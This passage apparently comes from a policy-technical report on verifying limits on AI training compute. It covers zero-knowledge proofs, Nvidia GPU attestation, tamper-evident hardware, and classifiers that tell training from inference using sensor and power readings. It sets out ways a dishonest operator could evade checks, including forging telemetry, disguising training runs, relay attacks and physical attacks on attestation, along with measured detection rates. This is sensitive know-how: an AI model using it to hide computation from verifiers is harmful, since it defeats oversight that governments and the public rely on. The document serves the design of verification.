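Three exclusions matter more at today's frontier. *Mixture-of-experts* models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, chosen while the model runs. The operator would have to commit to every choice and prove it, and the pattern of network traffic would change from step to step. In reinforcement learning, the operator can't commit in advance to data the model has yet to produce, but it could commit to the random seeds and later prove that the model produced the data. Peigné-Lefebvre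 and colleagues would begin with mathematics and coding tasks, where a fixed rule decides whether an answer is right. Training spread over several sites raises the question of who controls the taps on the links between them.

The blueprint describes all three as extensions that would not require a redesign. That may be true of the mathematics, but until somebody builds them, a developer could pass every check on its pre-training and do the most important later training unobserved.

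### Three years or ten

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029 counting from June 2026. They contrast this with six to ten years for special verification chips. The comparison favours their design because the six to ten years include manufacturing, certification and installation across whole clusters, while the 36 months end with a proof of concept. The strongest form of the blueprint also needs new hardware, an open and formally verified tap that can hash at least 400 gigabits a second.

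The preprint lists 13 open problems, three of them critical. One is to develop a faster deterministic version of attention for the operator. Another is to define exactly how numbers in the model correspond to bytes on the cable, which currently depends on the settings of Nvidia's communication software. The third and riskiest is to prove a backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic for a language model with at least a million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues concede that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. Abbaszadeh and colleagues demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation in 2024 for an image classifier with 10 million weights, using whole numbers, although the preprint states in one place that nobody has done so at this scale. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a proof for a full language model in floating-point arithmetic. Moving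 from a million weights to 405 billion within three years would be very fast, even with sampling.

Proof systems for whole-number arithmetic have improved quickly. According to the preprint, earlier systems plateaued at about 13 billion weights. By November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) could prove inference on models with 32 billion weights in 41 to 50 times the time it takes to run them. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that handles a mixture-of-experts model with 400.7 billion weights. Neither system proves training, and Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Both replace the original model with a whole-number version, and in one of Solberg's tests the two versions produced the same next token only 86.3% of the time. A company can avoid this mismatch by offering customers the whole-number version, but frontier developers don't train in whole numbers. If they did,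 the random-vector check would work again and much of the blueprint's difficulty would disappear.

Wang has since obtained a grant to continue the work, and his first goal is to bound pre-training computation. He is more cautious in his Manifund proposal, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), than in the preprint's title. He writes that the project would most likely fail by finding only protocols that are robust but too expensive, or affordable but open to attack.

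Other researchers are planning around the same uncertainty. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also combines network taps with random sampling, but its tentative first choice is re-execution in a sealed facility, with zero-knowledge proofs as a backup if they mature. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* instead looks for a property that inference has and frontier training necessarily lacks. An operator could then show that its data centre did no frontier training, rather than prove that a declared run obeyed the rules.

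## Hardware attestation on NVIDIA GPUs

Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, attestation requires the verifier to trust the chip that ran the computation. The chip signs a description of its hardware, firmware and settings with a key that its owner can't read, and the verifier believes the description because it trusts the chip's maker. Signing takes almost no computation, and attestation is part of the confidential computing that Nvidia already sells. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* now also lists the newer Rubin GPUs. But Nvidia designed confidential computing to protect customers' data from cloud companies, and verifying a training limit would require a different kind of report from the one these chips sign today.

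### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Confidential computing protects data during processing by keeping them in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. On a server, this is usually a *confidential virtual machine*, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the rest of the server can't use. Intel and AMD sell CPUs with this feature, and the H100 needs one to run in confidential mode.

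Two accounts explain how the H100 extends the protection to the GPU. One is a company white paper, Nertney (2023), *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*. The other is an independent study by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Suppose a customer rents an H100 and wants to know whether it can safely load its secret weights:

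1. *Fixed key.* During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private key into microscopic fuses in the chip and destroys all other copies. It also issues a certificate that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.
2. *Measured start-up.* When the chip starts, a permanent built-in program checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and that piece checks the one after it. The chip also hashes some of the firmware and mixes the result with its fused secret to derive a second key, the attestation key.
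3. *Encrypted link.* The GPU and the driver software in the customer's virtual machine agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Data pass through a staging area that the server's owner can read, so the sender encrypts them first. A firewall blocks the owner from most of the GPU's controls and memory.
4. *Signed report.* The customer's software sends the GPU a random number of at least 128 bits. The GPU returns a report that includes this number and 64 records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a setting. It signs the report with its attestation key.
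5. *Verdict.* The software follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them. It then compares the hashes with Nvidia's reference values. If everything matches, the customer can send its weights.

The random number stops the server's owner from reusing an old report. If the owner saved a good report on Monday and loaded older firmware with a known flaw on Tuesday, the saved report would fail because Tuesday's challenge would contain a new number.

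Confidential mode doesn't slow the GPU's arithmetic, because the data in the GPU's own memory are not encrypted. It does slow communication between CPU and GPU, which Nertney says is limited to about 4 gigabytes a second. Training a large model also requires fast links among many GPUs. The first software releases allowed only one confidential GPU per virtual machine. Later releases allow several, but Gu and colleagues report that on Hopper these releases leave traffic between GPUs unencrypted for speed, although the 2023 white paper described encrypted transfers. Nvidia planned to add this encryption with Blackwell.

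### What outsiders can confirm

Most of this system is proprietary. Nvidia publishes the source code of some of its drivers, but not of the GPU's firmware or of CUDA, the software through which programs use the GPU. Gu and colleagues had to piece together the design from patents, talks and intercepted messages between components. They couldn't establish which of two security processors signs the report, because one of Nvidia's talks contradicts its patents.

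Researchers tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million addresses in the H100's control space from the position of a hostile server owner. In normal mode, 7.94% of the addresses returned a non-zero value, compared with only 1,042 addresses, or about 0.02%, in confidential mode. This is strong evidence that the firewall works, but Nvidia hasn't documented what those 1,042 addresses do.

They also traced six kinds of traffic between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU and driver encrypted most of the commands and bulk data but left some of the accompanying information readable. A hostile owner could follow the progress of management commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. How long large transfers took also revealed something about their size. The researchers learned the least about CUDA, which carries the customer's weights, data and programs. They saw which encryption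 keys it requested but could only speculate about how it used them. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

An outsider can confirm that an attestation report has a valid signature and that its hashes match Nvidia's list. But a hash only identifies a piece of firmware, and nobody outside the company can check that the firmware does what Nvidia claims. Nvidia's reputation may be enough for a business customer, but a rival government would probably want to read the source code, compile it and check that the result has the same hash.

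Confidential computing is well beyond the prototype stage, but organisations still find attestation difficult. VentureBeat reports that in a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, 18% of organisations used the technology in production and 57% were piloting it, while 84% of respondents had trouble validating attestation.

### What Rubin adds

Nvidia's Rubin generation extends confidential computing from single chips to a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which Nvidia lists as in full production, combines 72 GPUs with 36 CPUs. Nvidia's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* describes the rack as one trusted environment, with encryption on the links between GPUs, between CPUs and GPUs, and to other devices.

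This matters for a training limit because a single rack could now reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine days. That assumes each GPU runs at half the 35 × 10¹⁵ operations a second that Nvidia quotes for training with 4-bit numbers. Much of the traffic would stay inside the rack, so taps on the cables between racks couldn't record it.

Attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single system is still an open problem, according to the abstract of a June 2026 talk by Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at Nvidia. The abstract also lists gaps in the standards for attestation policy, and relay and substitution attacks. In a relay attack, a genuine chip elsewhere might answer a challenge on behalf of the one under inspection.

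Vera Rubin racks also concentrate trust in Nvidia, which designed both their CPUs and their GPUs. An H100 in confidential mode relies on another company's CPU, so its user has to trust both companies.

### What a report would need to contain

The H100's attestation report identifies the chip, its firmware and its settings. It does not record which programs ran, how long the chip was in use or how many operations it performed. With the same firmware, a chip would return the same hashes whether it had spent the month training a model or running one to answer questions. The report also describes a single moment, so an operator could pass a check and restart the chip for a prohibited run minutes later.

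Nvidia says Rubin users can also check that "the running workload" matches reference measurements supplied by Nvidia. This could help identify a standard program, but Nvidia has no reference measurement for a developer's secret training code unless the developer provides one. Recognising a program also doesn't show how much computation it performed.

A verifier could ask for proof that the chips ran only approved programs. The basic components exist, because CPU attestation can already cover the software in a virtual machine. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) mentions two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are using attested environments to produce credible records of how a model was trained. Choosing which programs to approve is difficult. Approving the hash of a Python interpreter, for example, would be almost useless, because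 the interpreter will run any script. An approved inference program would have to be unable to load other code or update its weights. Developers also change their training code constantly, and someone would have to approve each version.

For a compute limit, the parties could instead approve a small program that counts operations and leave the rest of the code private. Take the operator with 10,000 H100s again, with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per run and a report every 90 days. The report for one chip might look like this:

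| Item | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's random number | New for every report | Rules out an old report |
| Chip identity and firmware hashes | One H100 with approved firmware | Identifies the chip, as reports do today |
| Hash of the virtual machine's software | Matches the version both sides inspected | Identifies the counting program |
| Approved inference | 1,520 hours | Accounts for time without training |
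| Training | 620 hours on run J | Links this chip to others in the same run |
| Operations counted for run J | 1.1 × 10²¹ | Allows the verifier to add up the run |
| Time with no signed record | 20 hours | Limits what the operator could have hidden |

If 800 chips each report this much work on run J, the total is 8.8 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the ceiling. Without the reported counts, a verifier that knew only the hours would have to assume the chips ran at full speed. Its upper bound would be 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an honest operator would fail. If run J started from trained weights, the total would also have to include the earlier training.

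Twenty unrecorded hours on each of 10,000 chips add up to 200,000 chip-hours, enough for 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP at full speed. A separate hidden run of that size would stay under the ceiling, but the operator could instead have continued run J, bringing its total to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, above the ceiling. To rule that out, the verifier could allow only about 33,000 unrecorded chip-hours, or 3.3 hours per chip. Alternatively, the chips could encrypt run J's weights before releasing them, so that only other attested chips could load them. The operator then couldn't continue the run during unrecorded hours.

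The verifier doesn't have to see any of these figures. A program in a protected virtual machine could collect all 10,000 reports, do the calculations and sign a single statement that no run on the listed chips exceeded the ceiling. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary like this, which would show that a model's training stayed below a limit without revealing the exact figure. As in Shavit's design, the list of chips would have to be complete.

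### When the owner is the suspect

Confidential computing assumes an honest customer and a possibly dishonest server owner. The owner can switch confidential mode off, but the customer will notice when it requests an attestation report and can refuse to send its data. Under a training ban, the operator may own the machine, the code and the data. An operator that owns all three loses nothing by switching the mode off, so the verifier has to count every hour outside confidential mode as unrecorded.

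The virtual machine is a second problem because it holds the customer's code and data and has full authority to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises it effectively undermines the GPU's protection too. Ordinarily the customer chooses the software inside and has every reason to keep it trustworthy, but here the suspect chooses it, so the report in the example has to include a hash of that software.

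Physical access is the most serious difference. Nertney's white paper covers basic physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the connection between CPU and GPU, but excludes sophisticated ones. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an earlier paper by the IBM and Ohio State team, explains that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory during use because an attacker would have to open the chip's packaging to read it, which the paper describes as highly impractical. That is probably true for a dishonest employee at a cloud company, who would risk wrecking an expensive chip, but a government could afford to ruin hundreds of chips while it learned how to do it.

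In October 2025, Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* demonstrated a much easier attack, showing that a cheap physical attack can defeat CPU attestation and, with it, GPU attestation. Intel responded in a security notice, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), that such physical attacks remain out of scope. That limit is defensible for a product aimed at cloud customers, whose providers guard their buildings and depend on their reputations, but a treaty verifier can't accept it because the suspect controls the building.

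### Guards, enclosures and open designs

Guarding the site is the quickest remedy and would work with existing chips. Inspectors, cameras and seals could prevent the operator's staff from opening servers unobserved. But large data centres constantly need repairs, and someone would have to watch each repair. Guarding the site would also bring back the human inspectors whom attestation was supposed to replace, although they would watch doors and servers and wouldn't need to read code.

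Another option is to seal the chips in enclosures that reveal tampering. Petrie and Aarne argue that this is enough for verification, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. The 10,000-chip example supports their argument. A hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 260 chips that give false reports. If the operator had to open an enclosure for each one, the 115 random checks calculated earlier would very probably find at least one. This assumes that inspectors can recognise tampering and that every report belongs to one particular chip, an assumption that relay attacks could violate.

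A promise about future use needs stronger protection, because a state that openly leaves the agreement doesn't care whether its enclosures show damage. The enclosure would have to disable the chip before anyone could get around the controls.

Petrie and colleagues propose new hardware for both purposes, called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a much simpler chip called a guarantee processor, through which all data and instructions would pass. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip. The tamper detector would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

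The guarantee processor could report on the chip's work or enforce rules, for instance by refusing to continue a training run without a licence. It might also require a firmware update every three months and block the AI chip if the owner didn't install one. Depending on the agreement, the owner alone might set the rules, or a group of states might have to approve them. The whole design would be open source.

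For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne favour a version in which the guarantee processor controls the data path into and out of the AI chip. The verifier then doesn't have to trust the chip's inner workings. An outside company might be able to build this by replacing the chip's network controller, without help from Nvidia or another chipmaker.

None of this is ready to install, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as conceptual. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading designs. Older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Their target was deployment by 2027.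 Retrofitted devices could arrive sooner but may be easier for an attacker to separate from the AI chip.

### One company's keys

Every attestation check on an Nvidia GPU relies on Nvidia's root certificate. Whoever controls the company's signing keys could certify a fake chip, sign firmware that reports false hashes, or revoke the certificates of honest operators. A Chinese verifier would have to believe that the US government will never compel Nvidia to do this, and an American verifier would have the same worry about a Chinese chipmaker. Guards and enclosures wouldn't prevent this, because someone with the keys doesn't need physical access to the operator's servers.

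Open designs would address part of this objection. Both sides could inspect the plans of a guarantee processor and its software, and changes could require signatures from several governments. In principle, each government could also certify every device separately, so that no single signature would be enough. But the factory might not follow the inspected design, which is also a problem for Shavit's open designs, and Petrie and colleagues accept that both sides would need to monitor the supply chain. States that can't agree on any chip would need one of the designs that require no mutually trusted chips, such as network taps combined with re-execution in a sealed facility.

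Attestation is designed to reveal little. The verifier receives the chip's identity, some hashes and whatever totals the parties have agreed to disclose, but no weights, data or conversations. However, if the check goes through Nvidia's online service, the company learns which chip is being checked and when. Nertney describes a local alternative for disconnected sites, but it may rely on an out-of-date list of revoked certificates.

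Confidential mode also hides information that a verifier might want. It disables the H100's performance counters because they could reveal what a program is doing, and limits remote management to basic readings about the card's health. This protects the operator but could make it harder to classify a chip's workload from the outside.

In the worst case, firmware with a valid Nvidia signature could copy weights and conversations from the GPU's memory while the chip continued to produce reports that pass every check. The operator therefore relies on the same keys to keep its data secret that the verifier relies on for accurate reports.

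## Telling training from inference by a chip's own sensor readings

An attestation report doesn't show whether a chip was doing training or inference. Data-centre GPUs measure their own power draw, temperature and memory use, and these readings differ between the two. *Workload classification* means inferring what a chip is doing from readings like these. Rahman and Tajdari tested how well it works with the sensors built into Nvidia's chips, including when someone tries to disguise training as something else.

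### Why training leaves a pattern

Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it during inference, and roughly three times as much energy, because training adds a backward pass. An operator trying to disguise training can't avoid this extra work, because training requires the backward pass. But the sensors measure only energy, not the number of tokens, so their readings can't show whether a chip trained on one token or read about three.

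The classifier therefore also uses changes in the readings over time. Training repeats the same step thousands of times on batches of the same size, so power tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm. The chip must also store the results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them, so memory use climbs at the start of a run and then levels off. The load during inference usually depends on users' requests, which arrive irregularly and need answers of different lengths.

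A single snapshot would be much less reliable. Rahman and Tajdari measured how many operations an H100 performed per byte fetched from memory in 286 deliberately difficult cases, none of which involved training. In 101 cases (35%), the result fell within the range typical of training.

### Nine readings a second

The readings come from the Nvidia Management Library (NVML), software that reports on the state of a GPU. Once a second, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of them: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going to and from the rest of the server. Collecting these doesn't measurably slow the chip, but a more detailed Nvidia profiling tool makes programs run 13 to 54 times slower.

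They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining, physics simulations and video rendering. They disguised 421 of the training runs.

They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, including average power, how much it varied and how strongly it repeated. They then classified the windows with a *random forest*, which is a set of decision trees (400 in this case). Each tree is built from a different random selection of the data. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the statistics, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. The forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the chip was training. A verifier that wants to miss as little training as possible can raise an alarm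 even when this probability is low, but it will get more false alarms.

On previously unseen runs, the classifier labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others (its false-positive rate). The paper presents this as a result for undisguised work, but the figures cover 1,396 runs, which must include nearly all the disguised ones, so they describe a classifier that already had examples of each disguise.

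Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on unfamiliar hardware, each time training it on eight GPU models and trying it on the ninth. Its accuracy was 100% for every model except the B200, for which the paper gives 99.4% in one place and 99.8% in another. A verifier with readings from a wide range of chips could therefore probably use the same classifier on a similar new one. But a classifier trained on a single consumer card was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. Accuracy was slightly lower for unfamiliar programs than for unfamiliar chips, averaging 97.6% when the programs were undisguised.

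The experiments were small compared with frontier training. The 1,404 runs took about 65 hours in total, averaging less than three minutes each, and none used more than eight GPUs. A single step of the frontier run in the 2026 blueprint would take about 47 seconds, longer than a whole window, so that run's rhythm might look different. Rahman and Tajdari also acknowledge that they didn't test inference for many users at once. This is probably the most common lawful work in many AI data centres, so the false-positive rate there could be quite different.

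### How often disguises work

The disguises came in 20 families, developed over five rounds. In each round, Rahman and Tajdari designed new ones to exploit weaknesses in the current classifier, then retrained it on the results. The detection rates depended mostly on what each side knew about the other:

| Situation | Disguised training detected |
|---|---|
| The classifier has seen only undisguised work | 0–100%, depending on the disguise |
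| It has seen examples of the same disguise | 100% |
| It has seen other disguises but not this one, on a single GPU | 94% on average |
| The same, on several GPUs | 99.6–100% |
| The same, but the evader has studied the previous version of the classifier | 43–87% |

The multi-GPU result is the most relevant to a training ceiling, because a prohibited run needs many chips. Communication between the chips adds to the pattern an evader has to hide. The 43% was for low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that changes few weights, and the 87% was for fine-tuning a whole model. These averages come from only three and eight variants, respectively.

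Rahman and Tajdari call it a disaster scenario if an evader has studied the classifier, and compare it to the theft of the software from a regulator. But under a treaty this could be the normal situation. An operator would want to inspect any monitoring program before letting it run in its data centre, and the inspection would reveal how the classifier works. The verifier could keep the classifier secret by running it elsewhere, but then the raw readings would have to leave the site.

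Disguises also take up chip time, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that this makes them uneconomic at frontier scale. If chips spend only a tenth of their time training, the chip time needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP rises from 560,000 H100-hours to 5.6 million, about a quarter of what 10,000 chips provide in 90 days. But an operator loses much less if the chips spend the rest of their time on inference that customers are paying for anyway.

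Some disguises made parts of the computer other than the GPU use more power, which an electricity meter records but the GPU's own sensors don't. On a desktop computer connected to a smart plug, the rest of the machine used 180 to 230 watts under four kinds of disguise, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work.

### Why most alarms would be false

A classifier with 98% accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 runs, of which 100 are forbidden training and the rest are lawful inference or other work. If the error rates for windows also apply to whole runs, the classifier catches about 99 of the forbidden runs. It also flags 3.06% of the 9,900 lawful runs, or about 303, so only about one in four of the 402 alarms is real.

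In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97% of the flagged windows were training. That share is higher than in the example because training made up most of their runs, whereas forbidden training is only 1% of the runs in the example.

Lawful training makes the problem worse, because the classifier detects training but can't distinguish permitted training from forbidden training. If 2,000 of the 9,900 lawful runs were small, permitted training runs, nearly all of them would set off alarms too. Of the resulting total of about 2,300 alarms, only one in 23 would be for forbidden training. To know which alarms it could ignore, the verifier would need declarations of the permitted runs and some way to check them.

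Repeated observation can remove many of the false alarms. A verifier that reacted to every flagged 30-second window would get about 88 false alarms a day from each chip that is not training, because a day contains 2,880 windows. It could instead wait until 20 of the 120 windows in an hour are flagged. If the errors are independent, a chip that is not training averages fewer than four flagged windows an hour and practically never reaches 20. Disguised training that the classifier flags in only 43% of windows would average about 52. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, combined successive windows from an external current probe and detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

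But the errors are probably not independent, because a lawful program that looks like training in one window is likely to look like training in the next one too. If the 303 false alarms in the example came from programs that the classifier always mistakes for training, watching longer wouldn't clear any of them. The verifier would have to investigate each program once and then add it to the classifier's examples.

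Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier respond to an alarm in steps, first asking for clarification and then checking the suspicious chips more closely. If doubts remain, the verifier might inspect more sensitive records or, in extreme cases, demand that the operator switch off the cluster during the investigation. Even the mildest of these steps would be a burden if the verifier had to repeat it hundreds of times. Frequent false alarms also help a dishonest operator, because a verifier that has just dismissed 300 of them may well dismiss a real alarm too.

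### Readings the operator can change

NVML readings pass through software on the server before they reach the verifier. If a customer rents GPUs from a cloud company, the company controls that software, so an honest company could use existing equipment to check the readings for undeclared training by the customer. But if the server's operator is the suspect, it can replace the readings from a training run with ones recorded during inference.

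Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) likewise describes their method as reliable when the operator isn't adversarial. For the method to work against a dishonest operator, the chip would have to protect and sign the readings, and the server would have to prove that it was running the genuine monitoring program, much as in hardware attestation. Current GPUs don't offer this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) says that anyone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters.

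Monfared and colleagues look for measurements that don't depend on the counters. In one test, the verifier sends the GPU a large matrix multiplication at an unpredictable moment and measures how long the result takes. A chip that is busy with other work takes longer. Another test uses access time to check whether data are in the GPU's own memory, since fetching them from elsewhere is slower.

These tests could show that a supposedly idle chip is busy, but late answers alone wouldn't show whether it is training a model or serving customers. The tests also take up computing time and electricity that the operator could have used for its own work. Monfared and colleagues describe them as rough indicators rather than proofs.

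### When training is mostly inference

Training is becoming harder to distinguish from inference as developers use more reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next set of answers. Writing the answers is inference, and it often takes up most of the training time.

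Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, found that writing answers, which is inference, took 49% of each training step for a workload with short answers and 58% for one with longer reasoning. Other studies they cite put the share between 70% and more than 90%, and *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives 70 to 80% for typical tasks. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports on training two Cantonese language models. In the main reinforcement-learning stage of the smaller one, which has 8 billion weights, a typical step lasted 462 seconds, and the model spent 373 of them writing answers. With 30-second windows, a classifier would get about twelve windows of inference and then three of other work.

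Counting only the windows that look like training could therefore greatly understate the size of a run. Suppose an operator uses 560,000 H100-hours for reinforcement learning and spends 80% of them generating answers. The classifier might label only 112,000 chip-hours as training. At half of peak speed, that is 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the draft treaty's ceiling for a new model. If the chips ran at the same speed while generating answers, the true total would be 10²⁴ FLOP. Chips often run further below their peak when generating text, so the gap in FLOP would probably be smaller, but the classifier would still miss most of the chip-hours.

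A developer can also generate the answers and update the weights on different chips. Most of the chips in such a run may never perform a backward pass, so a rule that defined training as work with a backward pass would not cover them. The European guidelines avoid a similar gap by counting the computation used to generate synthetic training data. To apply this approach, a verifier would need to know what the operator did with the answers, because a chip's power draw while it generates an answer can be the same whether the answer goes to a customer or into the next weight update.

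The timing of the work might still help, because in many systems all the chips must wait for the longest answer before the weights can change. Gholipour and colleagues point out that this makes generation during training different from ordinary service to customers, even though it uses the same software. A classifier might learn to recognise chips that repeatedly start together and then fall idle one after another. Rahman and Tajdari's categories of ordinary training runs do not include reinforcement learning, so their error rates don't show how well this would work. Developers also have commercial reasons to eliminate the idle time, and doing so would weaken the pattern.

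*Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* points out that developers can improve a finished model's performance by giving it more computation when it answers. If this becomes the main way to improve performance, limits on training compute may lose some of their effect, even if a verifier can measure training perfectly.

### A supplement or an early warning

Baker and colleagues list workload classification among 15 supplementary methods. They consider it too coarse to complete any of the main verification tasks, but they see a use for it in verifying rules that restrict only AI development. A verifier could use a trustworthy classification to separate development from other work and then examine only the development in detail.

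That would save a lot of effort if most of a data centre's work were inference. However, the error rates are large compared with the runs the verifier is looking for. For the operator with 10,000 H100s, a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 560,000 of the 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the other 21 million hours were lawful inference, a false-positive rate of 3.06% would mean about 640,000 of them were mislabelled as training. The total of flagged hours therefore couldn't show whether there was a hidden run. The verifier would have to find out what the flagged chips were doing, for example by repeating part of their work.

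Even a perfect classification would not be enough to verify compliance with more detailed rules. It would show whether a chip was training or running a model, but not whether the training data were permitted, which model was running, or for what purpose. An agreement that regulated these things would need evidence about individual workloads, which network taps and re-execution might supply.

Classification could still reasonably serve as the first layer of a verification system. Cloud companies already collect much of the necessary information to run their data centres, so they could start soon and at little cost. A verdict of "possibly training" would only trigger an inspection, so the classifier wouldn't have to prove a violation. This is reasonable as long as inspections are cheap enough for the verifier to follow up false alarms. The method would work best where a cloud company checks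 its customers. Between rival states, it would be of little use until chips can protect their sensor readings, because those readings come from the suspect. Scher and Thiergart also warn that states that control data centres might deliberately blur the distinction between training and inference.

### What the readings reveal

Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because the nine readings contain no weights, training data or conversations. But the readings do show, second by second, when each chip was working and how hard. On rented chips, anyone who can match chips to customers can see when a customer starts a large job, how many chips it uses and when the customer's service is busiest. Memory use also gives a rough idea of a model's size. For example, a model with 70 billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 140 gigabytes before it processes any text.

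A verifier that asked for more detailed measurements to reduce false alarms would also learn more about the operator's customers. Rahman and Tajdari cite WAVE, a system that identified families of inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy from 24 performance counters. Their own readings are much less detailed than those counters.

The operator could limit this leakage by running the classifier inside the data centre and sending out only its verdicts. On an ordinary day, the operator would then send a short list of flagged chips instead of nearly 780,000 readings per GPU.

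## Telling training from inference by a probe on one GPU's power cable

An operator can forge the readings from a GPU's own sensors, but can change the current in its power cable only by changing what the GPU is doing. A verifier can measure that current with its own probe. Two studies have tried this, each on a single H200, an Nvidia data-centre GPU closely related to the H100. Both used a Rogowski coil, a loop that clips around the cable and picks up the current's magnetic field, so nobody has to cut the cable or install software on the server. The coil senses only changes in the current, so the method depends on the pattern of the signal, not on how much power the GPU draws.

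### A dip when the weights change

Gargiulo and Kulp, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second traces at about 10 million readings a second. They ran each of 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, ten times in inference and ten times in each of three kinds of training. The other 250 traces came from 25 non-AI workloads, which included sorting, generating random numbers and leaving the chip idle.

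They reduced each trace to 30 statistics, most of which describe how the signal's strength is spread over low and high frequencies. One random forest, the type of classifier that Rahman and Tajdari used, separates AI work from everything else, and a second separates training from inference. On models it hadn't seen before, the second labelled 97% of the traces correctly. Always guessing "training" would have been right for 55%.

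The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in current during the weight update, a step that inference doesn't have. The forward and backward passes keep the arithmetic units busy, but during the update the chip spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so it draws less current.

Every training trace in the study contained at least one complete update. In a frontier run with 47-second steps, most five-second windows would contain no update at all, so the verifier would have to watch for at least a full step. The inference traces also cover a narrow range of work. They include models reading batches of text of the same size as in training, which is harder to tell from training because reading is the same work as a forward pass, but they don't include models writing answers.

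### Disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded another 680 traces of training disguised as inference, using four kinds of disguise. A classifier that had seen only undisguised work caught one kind every time but the hardest kind only 30 to 74% of the time. They next gave the classifier examples of three disguises and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each disguise. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88% under the remaining one, a form of low-rank adaptation that was also the hardest to detect from the chip's own sensors. Both ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average over the 17 models.

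An extra rule closed most of this gap. If the classifier labels a trace as inference but it contains a brief, deep dip with the right mix of frequencies, the rule changes the label to training. This raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold just high enough that none of their genuine inference and non-AI traces would trigger it, so the lack of extra false alarms on those traces is not evidence that the rule would avoid them on others. When they set the threshold on some traces and tested it on others, the false-alarm rate rose somewhat. They also designed the rule for this disguise, and an operator that knew about the rule might find a way around it.

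The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. If this also held for large runs, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take between 780,000 and 1.8 million H100-hours instead of 560,000. For the operator with 10,000 chips, that is 3.6 to 8.4% of all its chip-hours over 90 days, so a verifier that samples chip-hours would be more likely to sample the run.

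### Checking a chip against its declaration

A classifier has to learn what training looks like, including disguises that nobody has invented yet. Kimpson avoids this by adopting a suggestion from Scher and Thiergart. The operator declares what a chip does, and the verifier builds a model from recordings of that work, without any examples of forbidden work, and later flags anything that looks different.

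In Kimpson's experiment, the declared work was serving a small language model, which consists of processing prompts, generating answers and idling. Recordings of this work form the *reference*. A program cuts them into five-second windows, calculates 25 statistics for each, and then fits a *one-class model*, which learns from examples of only one category, here declared work.

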